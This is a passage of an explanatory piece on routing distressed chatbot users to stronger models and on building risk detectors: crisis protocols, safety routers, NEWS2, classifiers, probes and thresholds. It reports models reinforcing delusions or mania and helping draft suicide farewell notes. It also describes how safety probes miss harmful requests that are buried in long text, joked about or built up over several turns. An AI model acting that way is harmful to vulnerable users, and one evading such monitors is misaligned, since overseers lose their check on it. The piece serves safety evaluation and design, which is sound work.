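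A measured gain can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which had a warmer tone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*, the Instant version's score for resisting emotional dependency fell from 0.986 to 0.945. If the rest of each score represents failures, the failure rate rose almost fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.5%. A service therefore has to repeat the comparison whenever either model changes.

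### Guidance or a stronger model?

Services often give the model they escalate to special instructions for handling risk. If its replies are better, the instructions may be the reason rather than the model. The Sword Health study by Areias and colleagues is useful here because it changed the instructions but kept the model the same.

The researchers built 200 fictional patients from real mental-health posts. A language model played each patient in conversations with GPT-5-chat and with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Each conversation ran normally until Sword Health's classifier flagged a message and its second check confirmed the risk. The researchers then split the conversation into two branches, which the same model continued with a written safety protocol in one and without it in the other.

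Both branches had identical histories up to the split, so the patient's story and the model's earlier replies could not explain any difference between them. Under the protocol, the model was to acknowledge what the patient had disclosed, respond supportively and recommend help that matched the risk. If the risk was ambiguous, it was to ask for clarification first. The protocol drew on tools clinicians already use, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the Stanley-Brown Safety Plan.

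Five licensed psychologists from outside the company rated the conversations without being told there were two conditions. They looked for "proper escalation", meaning a clear and proportionate safety response with suitable questions and crisis resources. Otherwise, they rated the response as too weak, too strong, or missing. "Escalation" here describes what the model writes to the patient, and the conversation never moved to another model.

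| Replying model | Proper escalation without the protocol | With the protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 62.9% (27.9 to 85.9) | 88.5% (68.6 to 96.7) | 25.6 points (7.2 to 50.0) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3% (14.0 to 44.7) | 87.5% (66.0 to 96.0) | 59.2 points (39.3 to 73.5) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, and they are very wide. The protocol almost certainly helped both models, but for GPT-5-chat the true improvement could be anywhere from slight to very large.

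Most of the improvement came from having fewer responses that were too weak, such as listing general resources when the patient needed a direct safety recommendation. These fell from 31.5% to 6.2% for GPT-5-chat and from 63.9% to 4.3% for Qwen. Neither model ignored the risk in more than 2% of cases, even without the protocol. Responses that were too strong increased by one or two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The psychologists saw no clear change in GPT-5-chat's rapport with the patient and a small improvement in Qwen's.

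If everything short of proper escalation counts as a failure, the differences in the table show the gain from escalating to the same default model with better instructions. Moving flagged conversations from unguided Qwen to unguided GPT-5-chat would raise proper escalation from 28.3% to 62.9%, or about 35 percentage points, whereas keeping them with Qwen and adding the protocol raises it by 59 points. Once both models have the protocol, switching to GPT-5-chat adds 1 point.

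This comparison between models is rough because neither model took over the other's conversations, and the intervals overlap heavily. But it suggests that a company could switch to a stronger model with a carefully written crisis prompt, see a large improvement, and credit the model for what the prompt did. The company can check this easily by giving the default model the same prompt and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

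Qwen's results also involved a stronger model, GPT-5-chat, which carried out the second check on every flagged message, whichever model was replying. So the study supports letting a weaker model write the reply once a stronger one has judged the risk, which is one form of staged detection. It doesn't show that Qwen could have judged the risk as well.

The study tested the GPT-5-chat version dated 3 October 2025, the date of OpenAI's update. OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards in 91% of hard self-harm conversations, whereas the psychologists judged that unguided GPT-5-chat escalated properly in 63% of the conversations they reviewed. These results show how much a failure rate depends on who defines failure. Both figures can be right, because the conversations and standards were different and many of Sword Health's cases involved harm to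 others.

Sword Health's detector caught 92% of risky conversations but only 57% of individual risky turns. The researchers attributed the lower rate for turns partly to disagreement among psychologists about when risk begins. The detector's specificity on individual turns was 96%. On two existing collections of single messages and posts, its sensitivity was 88% on both, and its specificity was 98% and 94%.

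It also handled self-harm better than threats to others. It caught 91% of self-harm conversations, and all of its self-harm flags were correct. For harm to others, it caught 92% with a precision of 84% when a conversation counted as risky if at least one psychologist thought so. When a majority had to agree, precision dropped to 55%. A service that sends threats to human reviewers, and sometimes to the police, should give more weight to the 55% figure.

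The study's biggest weakness is its synthetic patients. Only 536 of their 1,200 background details came directly from the source posts, and the researchers inferred or generated the rest. A simulated patient also keeps talking until it considers the scenario finished, while a real one may give a vague answer to a screening question and close the window. The psychologists agreed only moderately on whether a response was proper (0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also rated responses only in risky conversations, so the study doesn't show how the protocol would affect users flagged by mistake.

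Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, which developed the system. Using outside psychologists who didn't know about the comparison reduces concern about bias, although some may have noticed that certain replies followed a protocol. An independent replication with real conversations would be much more useful than another simulated study from the company.

### Comparing escalation with the best single model

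An escalation system can do better than its default model and still do worse than a single model that handles every request. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) makes this comparison for safety routers, which choose a model for each request. It compares them with the *best fixed model*, the one with the lowest average rate of harmful output when it handles every request.

They write the difference between the two as an exact identity:

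deficit = deferral rate × (−edge).

The *deficit* is the router's harm rate minus the best fixed model's. The *deferral rate* is the share of requests the router sends to other models. The *edge* is how much less harm those models produce on the deferred requests than the fixed model would have. All other requests go to the fixed model either way, so they don't affect the deficit.

Among the 1,500 true cases in the worked example, the best fixed model is the stronger one, which fails in 8% of them. Compared with using it for everyone, the escalation system "defers" the 10% of cases that the detector misses to a model that fails 12 points more often. The edge is therefore −12 points and the deficit is 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 points, or 18 more users for whom the system fails (138 instead of 120).

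If the target model handles every kind of conversation better than the default model, escalation can't be safer than giving the target to everyone. It can only come close, for less money and with less delay. Escalation can be safer only if the default model handles some conversations better than the target and the detector can identify which ones.

In a fair test, the evaluator also has to choose the best fixed model without looking at the test labels, which are the judgements of which replies were harmful. Otherwise the choice uses information that no company has when it deploys a system. With dozens of candidates, one is likely to do unusually well on any particular test, and picking it afterwards makes the router look worse than it is.

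Bhatti and Vaddina measured this with a public set of 393 harmful requests in seven categories, answered by 44 models. For each request, their router predicted how likely each model was to produce something harmful and favoured the safest. Tuning could also make the router rely less on the individual request and more on each model's average. They then tested it on categories they had left out of training.

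| Models available | Harm rate of the best fixed model, chosen with test labels | Chosen on training data only | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

At every pool size, the router did worse than the model chosen with hindsight. It could not have done better with all 44 models, because at least one model had produced no harm in each test category or group of categories. The router did better than the model chosen fairly, by an average of 0.7 to 3.1 points.

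Even that small lead had little to do with matching requests to models. The router was mostly a slightly better way of choosing one model for all requests. At the median, it tied with the fairly chosen model. With two models available, picking the one with the lower predicted average harm gave 98.2% of the router's improvement, and with larger pools, all of it.

Routing did much better when the test requests came from familiar categories, where the router beat even the hindsight choice on average. Given a harmful outcome and a harmless one, it ranked the harmful one as riskier about 86% of the time for familiar categories but only 65% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

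A mental-health service should expect some users to have risks that were absent from the conversations used to choose its escalation model. If a company chooses the model using conversations about suicide, for example, the measured gain may not carry over to a user in the middle of a manic episode. It would be safer to choose the model with one set of conversations and estimate the gain on another, including at least one kind of risk absent from the first.

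The exact numbers should be treated with caution. Harm in this test meant complying with dangerous requests, which is different from giving a distressed person poor support. The added penalty for an honest choice under shifting categories, compared with a random split, was about 4.1 points for pairs of models, but it fell to 1.1 when copyright requests were removed. Only three of the seven safety datasets examined passed the test for this effect that had been set in advance.

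They also had no dataset in which several models had naturally complementary weaknesses. On AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that use tools, one model was already so safe that a perfect router choosing before the task began could reduce harm by at most two points. A general chatbot and a model trained specifically for crises might complement each other much better. They didn't test that pairing, so a company that claims it works should show how the two models compare.

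The least harmful of the 44 models may be unpleasant to use, because it refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Giving it to everyone would annoy many of the 998,500 harmless users in the worked example, which is a better argument for escalation than any safety advantage the router showed.

### Where strong models still fail people in distress

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how models respond to people in crisis. It covered 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce tested them in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real use to make the simulated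 users more lifelike.

Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide when Transluce tested them through the developer interface (API). The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

On these figures, moving a delusional user from GPT-4o to any of the newest models would have reduced this failure by at least 33 points, but switching between two of the newest models could reduce or increase it by as much as 34 points. A model's general capability is a poor predictor of which will happen, so a company needs results for the two models it uses.

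The remaining problems often appear when a user presents their situation as a task. Recent models still help with creative writing about suicide even when the details suggest that the user is writing about themselves, and they sometimes help write farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce treats the creative writing as a grey area, which is reasonable because many people write about suicide without being in danger.

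According to Axios' *Study* (2026), good and bad behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the farewell note anyway. This is an improvement on older models, which were more likely to supply it without expressing concern. But a grader that checks only for a crisis line would count the reply as a success and badly inflate the measured gain from escalation.

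Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting distress behind such requests. Escalation may not help much here if the default model and the more capable model share that weakness. The detector may also miss the request, since a polite message asking for help with a letter doesn't look much like a crisis.

But if the detector does catch the letter, the system can tell the target model that the user seems to be at risk and why, which the target might not work out for itself. A model that would normally polish the letter might then ask who it is for. Sword Health's results make this plausible, but their protocol dealt with disclosures of risk in general, so a service would need to test farewell notes and fiction separately.

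It also matters whether the test uses the same product as users do. Transluce found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in consumer chatbot apps than through the API. But Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses from AI Chatbots through Consumer-Facing Interfaces and APIs*, found that chatbots answered suicide-related questions directly more often through the API (77.4% of the time) than in the apps (62.2%). They put 30 questions to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through each route, for 30,000 responses in total.

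The gap was widest for dangerous questions. Questions that clinicians had rated high-risk received direct answers 80.1% of the time through the API and 48.4% of the time in the apps. For very high-risk questions, the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%.

Cantor and colleagues sent single questions and recorded whether the chatbot answered them, while Transluce scored many behaviours over long conversations. An app could easily be better at refusing a blunt question about methods and no better at detecting a delusion that builds up over 20 messages. Some of Cantor and colleagues' questions were also low-risk, so a direct answer wasn't always a failure. The safest assumption for a company building on the API is that it won't get the app's protections and has to measure both models in its own product.

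## Choosing and building the risk detector

An escalation target can help only the users the detector flags. Most hospitals in Britain's National Health Service use a detector whose result a nurse can work out on paper, so it is a good first example.

### A score that a nurse can add up

The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) is a revised version of the early warning score described earlier. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) based it on six vital signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The nurse gives each sign 0 to 3 points, with more points for readings further from the healthy range. The nurse then adds up the points, including another 2 if the patient is breathing extra oxygen.

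The last column of the table scores an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery.

| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22: 2 points |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 94%: 1 point |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | | Oxygen | | Air: 0 points |
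| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 108: 1 point |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 104: 1 point |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responds only to voice or pain, or unresponsive | Alert: 0 points |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4: 1 point |

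Her small abnormalities add up to a NEWS2 total of 6, and a total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review. None of her readings is extreme, and neither her blood pressure nor her pulse would trigger a call at the Canadian hospital, where one criterion must be met on its own. A patient could reach 12 without any reading in the 3-point column.

The score adds points for oxygen to correct for the effect of treatment. If a nurse gave this patient oxygen and her saturation rose to 97%, she would lose 1 point for saturation and gain 2 for being on oxygen, for a total of 7. Without those 2 points, the oxygen would make her look healthier while she still needed it.

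The College's working group chose the points by combining patient data with clinical opinion. Because the whole rule is public, doctors could see where it went wrong. After the original version came out in 2012, many pointed out that patients with chronic lung disease can have low oxygen saturation even when they are stable. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for some of these patients. It also gives 3 points for new confusion, which the original didn't score. The College still advises against using NEWS2 in pregnancy or for children under 16, and it tells staff to escalate if they are more worried than the score suggests.

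### What the area under the curve leaves out

More complicated scores can do better, but not all do. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven campuses. Three were simple sums (NEWS, NEWS2 and the older Modified Early Warning Score), and three were proprietary AI scores (eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index). In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care.

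The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUROC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area is the chance that a random set of readings from a patient who deteriorated within the next 24 hours gets a higher score than a random set from a patient who didn't. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Type | Area under the curve | Share of readings flagged | Share of flags that were right |
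|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 3.3% | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Simple sum | 0.831 | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Simple sum | 0.829 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Simple sum | 0.757 | 5.9% | 8.2% |

The abstract gives 0.831 for NEWS, but the detailed results give that figure for NEWS2. Either way, a score that a nurse can calculate by hand did at least as well as two of the three AI scores.

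For the last two columns, Edelson and colleagues set each score's threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, about 51%, as closely as possible. At that setting the Rothman Index flags over a third more readings than NEWS, although their areas are almost identical. Scores with the same area can differ like this because the area covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half the ward, while a hospital uses only one or two at the strict end.

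The area under the ROC curve also does not account for the base rate. At this threshold, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) did not flag 94.5% of harmless readings, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms because deterioration within a day was so rare.

Measuring patients repeatedly lets nurses flag more of them and catch more of those who deteriorate. Only 6.0% of readings reached a NEWS of 5, but 31.8% of patients reached it at some point during their stay. Sensitivity was 51.5% when counted by reading and 84.2% when counted by patient. Scoring every message in a chat has the same two effects.

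The 0.066 gap between eCART and NEWS makes a large difference on the ward. eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and caught only 66 fewer of the 16,693 who deteriorated. But its warnings would have come later, a median of 22 hours before the event instead of 31.

eCART's lead warrants a little caution. The study's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that markets eCART. Rapid response nurses at four of the campuses were also receiving alerts on their phones during the study. Early treatment may have prevented some deteriorations that a score correctly predicted, and alerts may have prompted some of the transfers to intensive care.

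### Text classifiers and language-model judges

Risk detectors in chat services work from text or from the internal state of the model that processes it.

A text classifier turns a message into a list of numbers and applies a formula learned from labelled examples. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this at Microsoft with 3,072 numbers per message, training one weighted sum for each of eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. Their classifier checks the chatbot's replies instead of the user's messages, so a service could use it to escalate when the default model behaves badly, even if the user shows no sign of distress.

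The alternative is a *language-model judge*, a capable model that receives the text and a description of what to look for. A judge needs no training, and its owner can change what it detects by rewriting the instructions. But it is expensive to run. Akpinar and colleagues needed 24 calls for every reply because they asked their judge about each behaviour three times and took the majority answer.

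On replies labelled by a person, the judge had a precision of 80% and a sensitivity of 78%, compared with 76% and 74% for the classifier. Four points is a small loss for replacing 24 calls to a large model with eight weighted sums. However, the classifier was trained on the judge's labels, so training it still meant paying to run the judge. Both precision figures would be lower in real use, because the test replies contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic does.

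### Probes

A probe scores a conversation using the default model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token (a word or part of a word). The probe takes the activations from one layer and combines them across the conversation to produce the score. The model already computes these activations to write its reply, so the probe adds only its own small calculation.

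In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests to AI agents.

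The probes' mean area under the curve was above 0.91, about as good as that of medium-sized language-model judges, and they used roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model judge.

Those figures suggest that the worked example assumes an optimistic sensitivity. Its detector caught 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases at the same 1% false alarm rate. It would catch 645 at a sensitivity of 43% and 825 at 55%. "High-stakes" covers much more than suicide risk, so a detector trained for a single danger might do better. Still, a detector with an area under the curve above 0.9 can miss half the cases at a tolerable number of false alarms.

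Some of the probe's errors are easy to understand. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". Jokes lowered the scores of serious messages, as did putting a harmful request inside a harmless one, such as asking for a three-day plan for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. A probe could similarly miss a suicidal user who jokes about it or mentions it halfway through a question about homework.

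The easiest remedy is probably to label some real conversations. As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best judge that had received only instructions. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give their trained judges these examples, so those judges might have improved too.

Newer work mostly confirms that probes add little overhead. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that collecting the activations added no measurable delay when the model handled a single request and 0.067% when it handled eight at once. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. The probe's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite, though these figures have wide margins of uncertainty.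 The error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Most probes lack the transparency of NEWS2, because nobody can check thousands of weights by hand. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) comes closer by breaking the activations into features that people can interpret, then building each detector as a short logical rule, such as "feature A and not feature B". The rules used fewer than four features on average, and their mean accuracy over 24 tasks was 80.5%, about one percentage point below that of probes that used 16,000 features. That accuracy is far too low for detecting a rare danger. If the errors fell evenly on risky and harmless cases, such a rule would flag about 195,000 of the worked example's harmless users. The rule might be useful as a readable second check on a conversation that another detector has flagged.

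The default model's next-word probabilities can also signal risk. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) track how likely a chatbot is to use words from an emotional vocabulary at each step of its reply, including words it never writes. This adds only 2–3% to running time. The area under the curve was 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. Neither performs well enough to be much use alone. They also warn that a kind reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" may get a high score because it contains a bleak word.

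A company that runs its own model can afford to run a probe on every message. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see the activations, so it needs a text classifier for routine screening and a judge for the difficult cases.

### Staged detection

Running a judge on everything could double a service's computing bill if the judge is as large as the default model. The usual compromise is a two-stage system like Anthropic's, in which the judge runs only on what a cheap detector flags.

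Akpinar and colleagues' staged system calls the judge when the classifier's score passes a low threshold, and it flags a reply only if both agree. Precision rose to 86%, with a sensitivity of 76%, and the judge's workload fell by 73%. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations in which the eight behaviours are much rarer, it fell by 97%. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but replies the classifier misses never reach the judge.

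McKenzie and colleagues send the judge the cases about which the probe is least certain. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the call is worth making. The larger model, which they call the expert, may be just as wrong about an uncertain case, and the probe may be confidently wrong about another that the expert would get right. They propose to measure the benefit directly:

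delegation value = probability the expert gives to the correct answer − probability the probe gives to the correct answer.

This value is similar to the escalation gain, but it applies to a single message and measures the effect on the risk judgement instead of the reply. It is positive when replacing the probe's score with the expert's would help and negative when it would do harm.

One of the two case studies is a radiology report on a wrist with cysts and a partly torn ligament. The correct label was low-stakes. The probe gave that label a probability of 95%, while the expert gave it about 0%. The delegation value was therefore −0.95, and calling the expert would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

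The uncertainty rule would have sent this report to the more capable model anyway. That rule treats the scores nearest the middle of a batch as the most uncertain. This report ranked 24th most uncertain out of 128, which put it within the 20% of the batch that the budget covered.

A live system can't calculate the delegation value, because it doesn't have the correct answer. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict the value, using old messages for which they have the answer and both scores. For the wrist report it predicted −0.66, and the system kept the first probe's score. Its predictions are rough overall. With a strong expert, their rank correlation with the true values was 0.33, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

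Even rough predictions helped. With a budget that allowed expert calls on up to 35% of messages, the system's area under the curve was 0.040 higher than with the uncertainty rule, and its accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher. The method can also leave part of the budget unused. When the expert was worse than the probe on average, the system called the expert on about 35% of messages, even if the budget allowed 80%.

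A chat service would want a much smaller budget. Half the messages in these tests were high-stakes, compared with 0.15% of users in the worked example. If every user in that example had one conversation a week, a 35% budget would mean 350,000 expert calls a week. The smallest budget that Pona and colleagues tried was 5%, so the advantage at 1% is unknown.

### What the guarantee covers

The method can guarantee, with 90% confidence, either that the share of messages sent to the expert will stay within a set limit or that accuracy will reach a target. The operator tests a range of thresholds for the second probe on labelled messages set aside as calibration data, and keeps only the thresholds that pass a strict statistical test. The system then does as well as it can on the other measure.

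Pona and colleagues set a target of 80% accuracy and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data. Choosing a threshold that looked good enough on the calibration data missed the target 44% of the time. Their method, which applies the strict test, missed it 6% of the time, but in a third of the trials it found no threshold that passed.

An accuracy guarantee is unsuitable for rare risks, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.85% accurate in the worked example. The mathematics also works with other measures of error, so a service could limit missed cases instead, but it would need enough labelled true cases to test that limit.

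Both versions also assume that future messages come from the same distribution as the calibration data. The guarantee no longer applies if that assumption fails, which can happen when a service launches in a new country, when teenage users bring new slang, or when an update to the default model changes its activations.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* warns about relying on such limits. In one test with AI agents, a threshold chosen to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7% on new data. The procedure allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, so this could be bad luck, or the new data may have differed from the old. In another setting, there were only 23 harmless calibration examples, and the procedure returned no threshold.

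### From one message to a whole conversation

For any of these detectors, developers must decide how much text to score at once. Scoring each message separately is fast and simple, but it discards earlier context. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested the effect of losing context with 13,312 annotated excerpts from Chinese group chats. Models were worse at assessing suicide risk without the surrounding dialogue, and the strongest signs appeared only after several turns. These chats were between people, but the same probably applies to conversations with a chatbot.

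A detector given the whole conversation can instead miss a short disclosure among thousands of harmless words. Kramár and colleagues' results for cyberattack requests show that a probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines its scores.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks hidden in very long text missed | Attacks built up over several turns missed | Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged |
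|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all the text | 14% | 99% | 63% | 8% |
| Probe that takes the peak of a running average | 11% | 2% | 5% | 75% |
| Probe that takes the highest score of any ten-token window | 9% | 3% | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 9% | 6% | 14% | 20% |

Averaging scores across a whole text can dilute a harmful passage so much that the detector misses it. Taking the peak of a running average catches nearly all harmful passages, but it also flags three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. The ten-token probe, which Kramár and colleagues preferred, is a good compromise except when the danger builds up gradually. In those conversations, it misses three times as many attacks as it does in short messages. They used a model to write the multi-turn attacks, so results could differ with real attackers.

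McKenzie and colleagues found almost the opposite about averaging. Their best probes took account of every token, and probes that relied on the highest-scoring token did worse on most datasets. This is probably because a high-stakes situation usually shows throughout the text, whereas Kramár and colleagues had hidden a short request in a huge amount of code. Distress can take either form, so a service should test its detector both on long chats with a single disclosure and on chats where the user slowly declines without one.

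Risk can also change during a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots' concerning behaviour increased over the course of conversations with simulated users. The conversations fell into four groups: some stayed at low risk, some worsened gradually, some worsened early and stayed bad, and some worsened and then recovered. A detector that checks only the opening messages would miss the conversations that worsen gradually, and one that keeps only the highest risk score would continue to treat recovered conversations as high-risk.

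### Adding up risk across turns

A simple solution is to carry part of the old score forward:

running score = new message's score + 0.8 × previous running score.

Suppose the service escalates at a running score of 1, and a user sends a series of messages that each score 0.3. The running score goes 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and 1.01, so the fifth message triggers escalation. A user whose messages all score below 0.2 never triggers it, however long they talk, and the score falls if the conversation improves. A book club discussing a sad novel for an hour could also reach the threshold. These numbers are invented, and a service would have to tune them.

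*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system that estimates after each turn the chance that the conversation will become unsafe one turn later, two turns later and so on. To do this, it looks for earlier messages that bear on the latest one and compares the current combination with the previous turn's. RECAST needs only the text of the conversation, so it would work with a rented model.

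RECAST predicted 88.3% of safety failures, on average 2.4 turns ahead, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%. If each harmless user in the worked example had one conversation, that rate would produce about 123,000 false alarms in total. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues designed their harmless conversations to resemble the dangerous ones.

More seriously, the method may not work for distress at all. Lin and colleagues built their training set by altering and extending published attack dialogues, in which someone tries to trick a model into giving dangerous help. An attacker moves towards a goal in steps, but a person in distress may have no plan and may change the subject because the last answer upset them.

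A specialised system may also be unnecessary if a capable classifier can process the whole transcript. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a detector trained on artificial eight-turn conversations to track changes of topic, the build-up of sensitive information and the model's growing willingness to comply. On a test that combined human-written attacks with harmless conversations, the detector's area under the curve was 0.919, while Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, scored 0.997 with no special training for the test. The test conversations had only three user turns, which leaves little room for risk to accumulate. Areias and colleagues found no clear drop in their mental-health detector's performance between conversations of up to ten turns and those of 11 to 18, though their patients were simulated.

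### Several conversations

Even a perfect detector for one conversation can't connect warning signs spread over separate chats, which is the job of OpenAI's safety summaries.

When OpenAI introduced the summaries in May 2026, it reported gains from two changes. Training ChatGPT to make better use of context within one long conversation increased safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. With the summaries, which address risks spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

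As with its October 2025 results, OpenAI published only relative changes, so the gains in percentage points are unknown. The tests were internal and used difficult conversations designed to simulate high-risk situations, so the gains don't show how often the summaries help real users.

OpenAI also checked for side effects. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. These results are reassuring about everyday chats but provide little evidence about how a wrong summary affects the user it describes.

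The summaries also depend on detection in the first conversation, because a system that misses a warning sign there has nothing to pass on. A service could reduce this risk by setting a lower threshold for writing summaries than for escalating, but it would then hold sensitive notes about many more people who were never in danger.

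## Setting the threshold

The same detector can flag a hundred harmless users a week or fifty thousand, depending on the threshold. The right threshold depends mostly on how much escalation helps the people at risk compared with how much it burdens everyone else.

### A rule based on costs

Suppose the detector gives a conversation a probability p of involving real risk. Escalating it does an amount of good g if the risk is real and an amount of harm c if it isn't. The service should escalate when the expected good is greater than the expected harm:

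p × g > (1 − p) × c.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (g + c) > c, or

p > c / (c + g).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of g, the benefit of escalating when a user is at risk, to c, the harm of a needless escalation. If helping one suicidal user is worth 99 needless escalations, then g = 99 and c = 1, and the service should escalate when the probability that a user is suicidal exceeds 1/100, or 1%. If it is worth four, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

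The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold how bad they consider a missed case compared with an unnecessary intervention. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

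The benefit g is the escalation gain multiplied by the damage a failure does. With the 12-point gain in the earlier example, g reaches 99 only if a failed reply is 825 times as bad as a needless switch. If the gain is zero, the threshold rises to 100%.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule only works if the detector's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the conversations it scores at 5% involve the risk. A detector can rank conversations well without being calibrated. If a software error halved every probability, the area under the curve wouldn't change, but a conversation with a true probability of 1.5% would score 0.75% and fall below a 1% threshold.

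To check calibration, a service takes a fresh sample of conversations and has people label them without seeing the scores. It then groups the conversations into bands by score and compares each band's average predicted probability with the share that the labellers judged risky. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, the service can fit a curve that converts the scores into better probabilities, then test the curve on new conversations.

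Checking the accuracy of risk scores takes a lot of labelling when the risk is rare. If the scores are accurate, a thousand conversations scored at 1% should contain about ten true cases, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. It makes sense to spend most of the labelling on conversations scored near the threshold, where an error changes what the service does.

Training data is a common source of bad calibration. Many detectors are trained on data in which about half the examples are risky, so their probabilities are far too high for ordinary traffic. Odds can be used to correct this. With half-risky training data, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.15% of real users are at risk, the odds fall to about 9 × 0.0015, or 0.0135, which is a probability of about 1.3%. A conversation that the detector scores at 90% would therefore barely pass the 1% threshold.

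*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital alert system that used a threshold of 0.72, which its developers had not derived from data. For each monitoring period, the system estimated the chance that the patient would deteriorate within 12 hours, and 4.4% of periods were followed by a deterioration in that time. Only 621 of 160,748 periods reached the threshold, and the system caught 4.3% of the periods that preceded a deterioration. With a threshold of 0.153, calculated from the data, the system caught 35.2% of them, and 27.9% of its alerts were correct.

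Many hospital scores aren't probabilities. Stanford's cut-off of 65 on the Epic Deterioration Index, for example, is a point on a scale and doesn't mean a 65% risk. A hospital that wants to apply the cost rule to such a score first has to find out how often patients with each score deteriorate.

### Rarity and the price of specificity

In the worked example, raising the specificity from 99% to 99.9% at the same sensitivity would cut false flags from 9,985 to about 999, and so increase the positive predictive value from 12% to about 57%.

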